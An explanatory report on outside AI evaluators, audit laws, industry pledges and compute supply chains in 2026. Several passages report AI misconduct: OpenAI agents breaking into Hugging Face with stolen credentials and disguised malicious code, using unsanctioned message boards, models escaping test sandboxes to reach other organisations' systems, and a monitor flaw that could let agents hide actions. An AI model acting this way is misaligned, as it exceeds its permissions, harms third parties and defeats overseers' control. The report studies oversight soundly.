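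### What METR saw of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

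The independent evaluators received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI arranged conversations with its staff. Greenblatt (2026) called this an excellent precedent and said that the team took no payment. The team's analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

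The investigators could not query the internal model behind roughly 95 percent of the activity. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for deactivating it, but without the model nobody could rerun the episode under different conditions to see what caused it.

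OpenAI's agreement with the team also limited what the investigators could study. They could examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 7 and 13 July. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The scope excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards from May onwards and the continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had itself disclosed.

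With so little time, the team had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of tokens that OpenAI paid for. The team mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious, and a second AI analyst thought the first might have exaggerated. The investigators caught the mistake, but they could not check every transcript this way.

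METR has since urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigations would cover the training conditions behind an incident, which OpenAI kept out of scope in August.

### Evaluators that lost control of their tests

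Irregular, the start-up whose misconfigured test let Meta's model hack another company, also had problems with OpenAI's models. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported models acting beyond a test's intended boundaries. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, names Irregular and AISI in the incidents that OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

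Similarly, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised internet access during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one outside partner, and reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find the incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One took place in January and went unnoticed until August.

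Evaluators and developers share the blame. Developers supplied models without the safeguards in customers' versions, and Anthropic held transcripts that could have revealed the problem months earlier. But an evaluator that builds a sealed test has to make sure it is sealed. If it can't, its results may also be wrong, since a model with internet access can look up help that the tester thinks it lacks.

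Like AISI's July incident, these failures give developers a reason to insist on supervising evaluators. Supervision may make evaluators safer, but it also makes them less independent.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators inside Anthropic. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

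As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

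On 14 October, METR published its preferred terms, which include private interviews with staff. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with office space, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing the removed material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other staff cannot see the embedded team's work.

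Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic also says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is probably large enough to survive losing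 one contract, but the joint business gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

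- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
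- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but doesn't think OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they speak to.

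Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to each other. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before talking with that person in any depth. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

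The restriction on talking to staff may matter more than it would have a few months earlier. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which OpenAI disputes. Either way, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs might hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward, and Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

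The terms on which outside evaluators worked differed a good deal over five months:

| Engagement | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August | Six days on site | Transcripts and some staff | Full report, with important redactions noted |
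| METR at Anthropic, from October | – | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This gives OpenAI control over a large source of evidence, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

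### Influence without a veto

Critics of these arrangements argue that developers get credit for openness while deciding how open to be. They do get credit, as when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with a range of outside testers. OpenAI has also published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), its advice on how outsiders should test models like its own. One LessWrong reader of the Hugging Face investigation complained that OpenAI could refuse future access or stop providing free tokens if it disliked what METR and Redwood wrote.

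The public record does not show a developer punishing METR in this way. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Eight months after the risk report, Anthropic gave METR the best access it had given any outside evaluator. Anthropic could also have vetoed an October review of its next risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same.

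We only see the evaluations that took place, though. An evaluator that expects to need a developer's permission next year may soften a sentence without being asked, and a company can decline to invite a difficult evaluator without announcing it. Emerson's point about unused power applies here, because a company's right to block publication could affect what evaluators write even if the company never uses it.

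In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the estimate came from an 11-week assessment. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

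Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder to check. He argued in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would make the risks worse. This argument is reasonable for some details, but Anthropic decides which of its own details to withhold, and nobody can overrule it. Outsiders can't test much of METR's conclusion, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

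Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may have welcomed news that its research was speeding up. METR's other finding was more awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. Anthropic later delayed training its next model over safety concerns. METR's findings may have contributed to the delay, but the timing alone can't establish that.

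Evaluators reply to critics that they can change what developers do without having the power to forbid anything. METR called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and saw value in testing such arrangements before anyone formalises them. The three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring system provides some evidence for this view. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators did not verify the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

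Evaluators have also persuaded several competing companies to take part in the same exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR says each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. A company that stays out is more conspicuous if several rivals join, which gives the evaluator a little leverage it would not have with one company.

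These examples support a modest version of the evaluators' claim. Developers repair flaws they want to fix anyway, as they do after government testing, and they also tolerate criticism. It is much harder to find a case where an independent evaluator got a developer to do something costly that it did not want to do. Opus 4.6 went on sale after Apollo declined to assess it, and Sol went on sale after METR failed to measure it.

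The September pledges have made it somewhat harder for companies to avoid evaluators, because a company that has promised independent scrutiny needs an evaluator its critics trust. There are few such organisations, and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. That scarcity probably helped METR get better terms than SecureBio. But the pledges don't commit either company to a particular evaluator or scope. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, and they haven't yet agreed on what METR may examine.

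## Laws and accords that require outside audits

A law could settle some of the terms that METR and OpenAI are still negotiating. If it requires an audit, the developer has to hire an auditor and show them whatever the law entitles them to see.

Requiring outside audits makes developers more dependent on auditors as a group. As with rival testers, an individual auditor gains power only if the law limits which firms qualify, guarantees access, or takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

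The main European and American instruments differ on all of these points:

| Instrument | Who is covered | What an outsider checks | Who chooses and pays | What can follow a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; the code binds only signatories | The model's most serious risks | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
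| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own safety framework | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to take part | The risks of an AI system | The developer | Possible use as evidence in a lawsuit | Criteria for checkers by January 2028 |
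| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside check required | – | – | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Whether internal controls work | The developer | A report to a committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, after votes of 52–5 in the state senate and 110–0 in the house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit. It acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

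The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

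Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. But the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, so a company with lenient thresholds could get a clean report. The auditor also doesn't have to test a model. It could confirm that a company ran the biological tests it had promised without checking whether those tests were any good.

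This work is very different from what METR or Apollo does, and safety organisations may not get much of it. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. The safety organisation would then be a subcontractor, and the accounting firm would control the passage point.

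The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. This seems to rule out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

The Act gives auditors better access than many evaluators get by negotiation. An auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible ways to protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to support a critical finding.

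If an audit finds material deviations, the report must describe each one. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for the report are still entitled only to a redacted version. The Act also exempts from public records requests any unredacted report that officials hold, so its drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes get one.

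Only the attorney general can seek the main fines. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold. If each day of delay costs $10 million, as assumed earlier, a $3 million fine equals the cost of about seven hours of delay. But the audit needn't delay a release, because it happens once a year regardless of the company's release plans. Compliance is therefore cheap enough that even a small fine may be sufficient. With annual audits, however, a developer could release a model and replace it before an auditor reports on either.

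The Act's disclosure rule looks more like an obligatory passage point. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. Filing doesn't require a completed audit, though a later legislature could add that condition.

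The federal government could also take control of this passage point. If a federal rule requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, Illinois can let developers comply with that rule instead of its own. Developers would still need an audit, but federal officials would control its terms. A federal law that overrode state AI laws without requiring audits would eliminate the passage point.

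### California's list of checkers

California has done roughly the opposite of Illinois. It will designate qualified checkers, but it doesn't make anyone hire them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity, the latter a realistic concern after the escaped tests of 2026.

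The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that hires a designated organisation pays it at market rates. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives developers some reason to get an audit, but not a strong one.

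Earlier versions of the bill went further. One, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI audits. The law firm Pillsbury thought an early version might give certified developers a defence in court. Such a defence could have made certifiers hard to avoid even without a duty to use them, because companies would have paid for the protection. It would also have made a careless certificate much more harmful, since an injured person might have lost a good case because of it.

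Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March draft, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and made the Government Operations Agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct.

The Illinois and California laws could end up working together, though nothing in either law ensures this. Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. California will have a list, but it will not require developers to use it or to be audited at all. A developer that needs an Illinois audit might choose an organisation designated by California because the auditor's competence would be easy to defend. If other states or large customers came to expect this, the California officials who designate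 auditors would have real influence over audits that their state never required.

New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as sharing one regulatory template. Without Illinois's audit requirement, the template relies mainly on developers' accounts of themselves. An outside evaluator can help make those accounts more believable, but the developer can choose not to involve one.

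### Europe's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Developers of these models must reduce serious risks and evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but the Act doesn't require an outside evaluator.

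The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also go ahead without an evaluator if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

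The second exception is reasonable, because there are few good evaluators and a rule that nobody can satisfy would be useless. But a developer could exploit it by offering so little time or such restrictive publication terms that the best evaluators decline, and then reporting that it found nobody. The Commission would have to examine the developer's search to distinguish this from a real shortage.

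Meta declined to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it has. Developers can therefore avoid external evaluation more easily than they can avoid the underlying duty to evaluate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois fine for a single violation.

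These powers could give the Commission a kind of control that the laws above give no American body. If a company had chosen a friendly evaluator, the Commission could send in its own and act on the findings. It is hard to establish how far the Commission has used these powers, because by early December it had held them for only four months, it can exchange documents with a developer in private, and a formal fine normally takes far longer than four months to prepare. Developers may have changed their behaviour because the powers exist, but that effect would be hard to separate from their other reasons for testing.

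*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "passage point" for the EU's certification steps. Its evidence is a comparison of official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Guo and Zhang linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then calculated each term's eigenvector centrality, which is high when a term has links to other well-connected terms. In the EU texts, "conformity assessment" (0.455), "notified body" (0.451) and "quality management" (0.451) scored highest. The top American terms were areas of use such as education and employment, and the top Chinese term was generated content.

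Guo and Zhang conclude that these steps form a chain of certification that AI systems must pass through to reach the European market. This may fairly describe how the texts are organised, but the study measures the language of documents, not what companies do. A step can also have a high eigenvector score without being unavoidable, just as an evaluator can have many contracts and still be easy to replace.

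The term "notified body" can be central to the text of the Act even though many companies never have to deal with one. Notified bodies are outside organisations that certify products, and the certification steps apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not to general-purpose models as such. Even for high-risk systems, the Act lets many providers assess themselves without a notified body.

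### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

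The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The AI Responsibility Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet to develop standards themselves. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He also called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

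The accord has moved faster than any of the state laws. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for putting it into effect. The companies committed to hiring an auditor and forming an internal team by the end of the month, and to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The first Illinois audit is due almost a year later.

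A company can hire an auditor in four weeks, but the auditor can't examine much in that time. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up took 11 weeks and covered one question at one company. The commitment is also worded loosely enough that a developer could probably meet it by extending an agreement it already has. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with four evaluators to the accord.

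A signatory that ignored the accord would face no fine, but it might still face consequences. The administration has other powers over developers, as Anthropic's experience in the summer showed. Illinois law will also prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to have controls it didn't have could break that law.

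Who receives a bad finding also matters. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and directors have more power than an outside auditor to change what the company does. But customers and rival experts don't see the report, so they can't check it. The Illinois version makes outside checking easier but puts less pressure on the company from within.

The accord leaves open the possibility that the measures the companies have promised will become laws or regulations. If they do, the standards the signatories write in the meantime will be an obvious starting point, so the signatories have a good reason to take part in the meetings.

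### The example of credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. For decades investors bought these opinions because they found them useful. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings, provided the ratings came from a "nationally recognized" agency. SEC staff initially recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then wrote recognised ratings into their rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds.

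By then the agencies had begun to charge bond issuers instead of investors. Issuers needed a rating to reach these buyers, so ratings became obligatory in much of the market, but issuers could often choose the agency. Banks selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one with the most favourable answer. Large corporate borrowers had less choice because their investors usually expected ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

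The agencies rated Enron's debt as investment grade until days before the company went bankrupt in 2001. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Yet issuers kept buying ratings, for a reason the legal scholar Frank Partnoy had explained in the 1990s. The agencies were selling what he called regulatory licences, meaning that a recognised rating gave its buyer a legal benefit even if it contained little information.

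Congress tried to reduce this reliance in 2010 by telling federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but the same three firms still issue the great majority of ratings. Investors had written ratings into their contracts and were used to relying on them, and removing the legal requirement didn't create an alternative.

AI audit laws share the main weakness of this arrangement, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois and California ban fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest form of pressure, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that wants to keep a large client therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if its contract is proper.

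So far, the laws avoid creating a regulatory licence. A clean Illinois audit doesn't give a developer lower capital requirements, immunity from lawsuits or permission to release a model. The audit report has no official grade that others can rely on instead of assessing the risk themselves. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive in court has a similar effect, which is probably the best argument for having dropped the stronger legal defence. California will also have procedures for removing a checker, whereas the SEC recognised rating agencies for three decades without a formal system for overseeing them.

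AI auditors could be harder to discipline than bond rating agencies in one respect. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare ratings with results, but AI catastrophes are too rare to show which auditors are good at anticipating them. An auditor could be careless for years without anyone noticing, so its reputation will depend on whether outsiders can check its methods. Redactions in published audit reports therefore matter more than they would for a bond rating.

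The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. The state could assign auditors from a list and charge developers a fee, or it could use publicly funded centres. The Federation of American Scientists wants such centres to check the government's cyber benchmark. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so collecting the money wouldn't be a new problem. The state would have more difficulty finding people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

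### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think these rules serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that such rules tend to attract two groups of supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers because it removed their legal competition. In AI, the critics cast safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers.

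In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will regulate open models out of existence. Audits are a natural target for this argument because they cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over far more revenue than a small one.

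Evidence suggests that companies and advocates were involved in the legislation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by the three states as the basis for a de facto national standard. The Daily Herald reported that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could conduct audits, what audits should include and how to protect proprietary information. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of SB 813.

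Safety organisations also stand to gain from these laws. Required audits create paid work for people who can assess frontier models, and a state designation could protect established evaluators from new competitors. This doesn't make their concerns insincere or unimportant, just as a surgeon's training still matters even though doctors benefit from medical licensing.

The main reply is that small companies are exempt from the audits. Dario Amodei answered Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with under $500 million in revenue from California's earlier safety law, SB 53. Illinois uses the same figure. A start-up below it that trains a frontier model has to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. Audits would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic or OpenAI to stop start-ups from catching up.

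The objection still partly holds above the threshold, because the burden there is uneven. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent. That puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but it seems unlikely to put the company out of business, because training a model costs far more than any plausible audit.

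Company backing is also ambiguous evidence. A developer might support a law because it agrees with it, because the law would hurt rivals, because it expects something stricter otherwise, or because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. To separate these motives, we would need to see what the company asked legislators to change. The Illinois amendments provide some evidence of this. They delayed the duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens can't sue, which would help every covered developer and wouldn't keep anyone out.

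Stigler's broader point, that industries shape regulation to suit themselves, fits the evidence better than the claim about excluding competitors. Under the Illinois law, a developer writes the framework that its auditor checks. California's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The accord's signatories will develop their own standards. Engineers at these companies know things that legislators don't, so excluding them would be a mistake. But if large developers capture these rules, the audits will probably be easy for all of them to pass.

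## Chips and cloud computing as a point of control

A chip company could stop a developer from training its next model by refusing to supply chips, and so could a government with power over the chip company. An auditor can criticise the developer but can't stop the training, and evaluators have to wait until a model exists.

### From lithography machines to developers

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Chipmakers can make somewhat less advanced chips with older machines by printing a layer in several passes, as China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has done, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China. ASML still sells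 older equipment there and expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Taiwan's TSMC uses ASML's machines to manufacture chips that other companies design. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent, and TSMC's most heavily used advanced lines were full, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all chips, including simple ones for televisions, so they probably understate how much AI developers depend on TSMC. TSMC's advanced processes brought in 79 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News'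 *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but a designer would have to re-engineer a chip to use their factories.

Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. Fishman's figure of more than 85 percent of the AI chip market puts it close to a monopoly. Its rivals include AMD and the largest cloud companies, which design chips of their own. Google now sells its chips, called TPUs, to other data centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Its parent company has agreed to supply them through Oracle and Crux AI, as IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports. Developers therefore have an alternative to Nvidia, but TSMC makes the leading chips for all of these designers:

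```
                 Nvidia
               /        \
ASML --- TSMC --- AMD ---- Cloud providers --- Developers
               \        /
                 Google
```

Some developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres. Others rent most of their chips from cloud providers. Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX (which includes xAI) 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 percent each (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX reached the top ten for the first time (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026), so two frontier developers are now also suppliers. AI makes up only about a third of the cloud market, and the shares for AI alone may differ.

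Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The squares of the eight cloud shares above add up to about 1,340, while TSMC alone adds more than 5,250 to the score for contract chipmaking.

| Step | Largest supplier | Concentration score | Substitutes | Who can refuse supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Older machines, at higher cost | ASML, the Dutch government, the US |
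| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, 72.5% | At least 5,300 | Samsung, Intel, SMIC | TSMC, Taiwan, the US |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 85% | Over 7,200 | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia, the US |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, 26% | At least 1,340 | Many | Each provider and its government |

A developer that one cloud provider turned away could go to another, though perhaps not quickly. Amazon's chief executive says that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the new capacity almost as fast.

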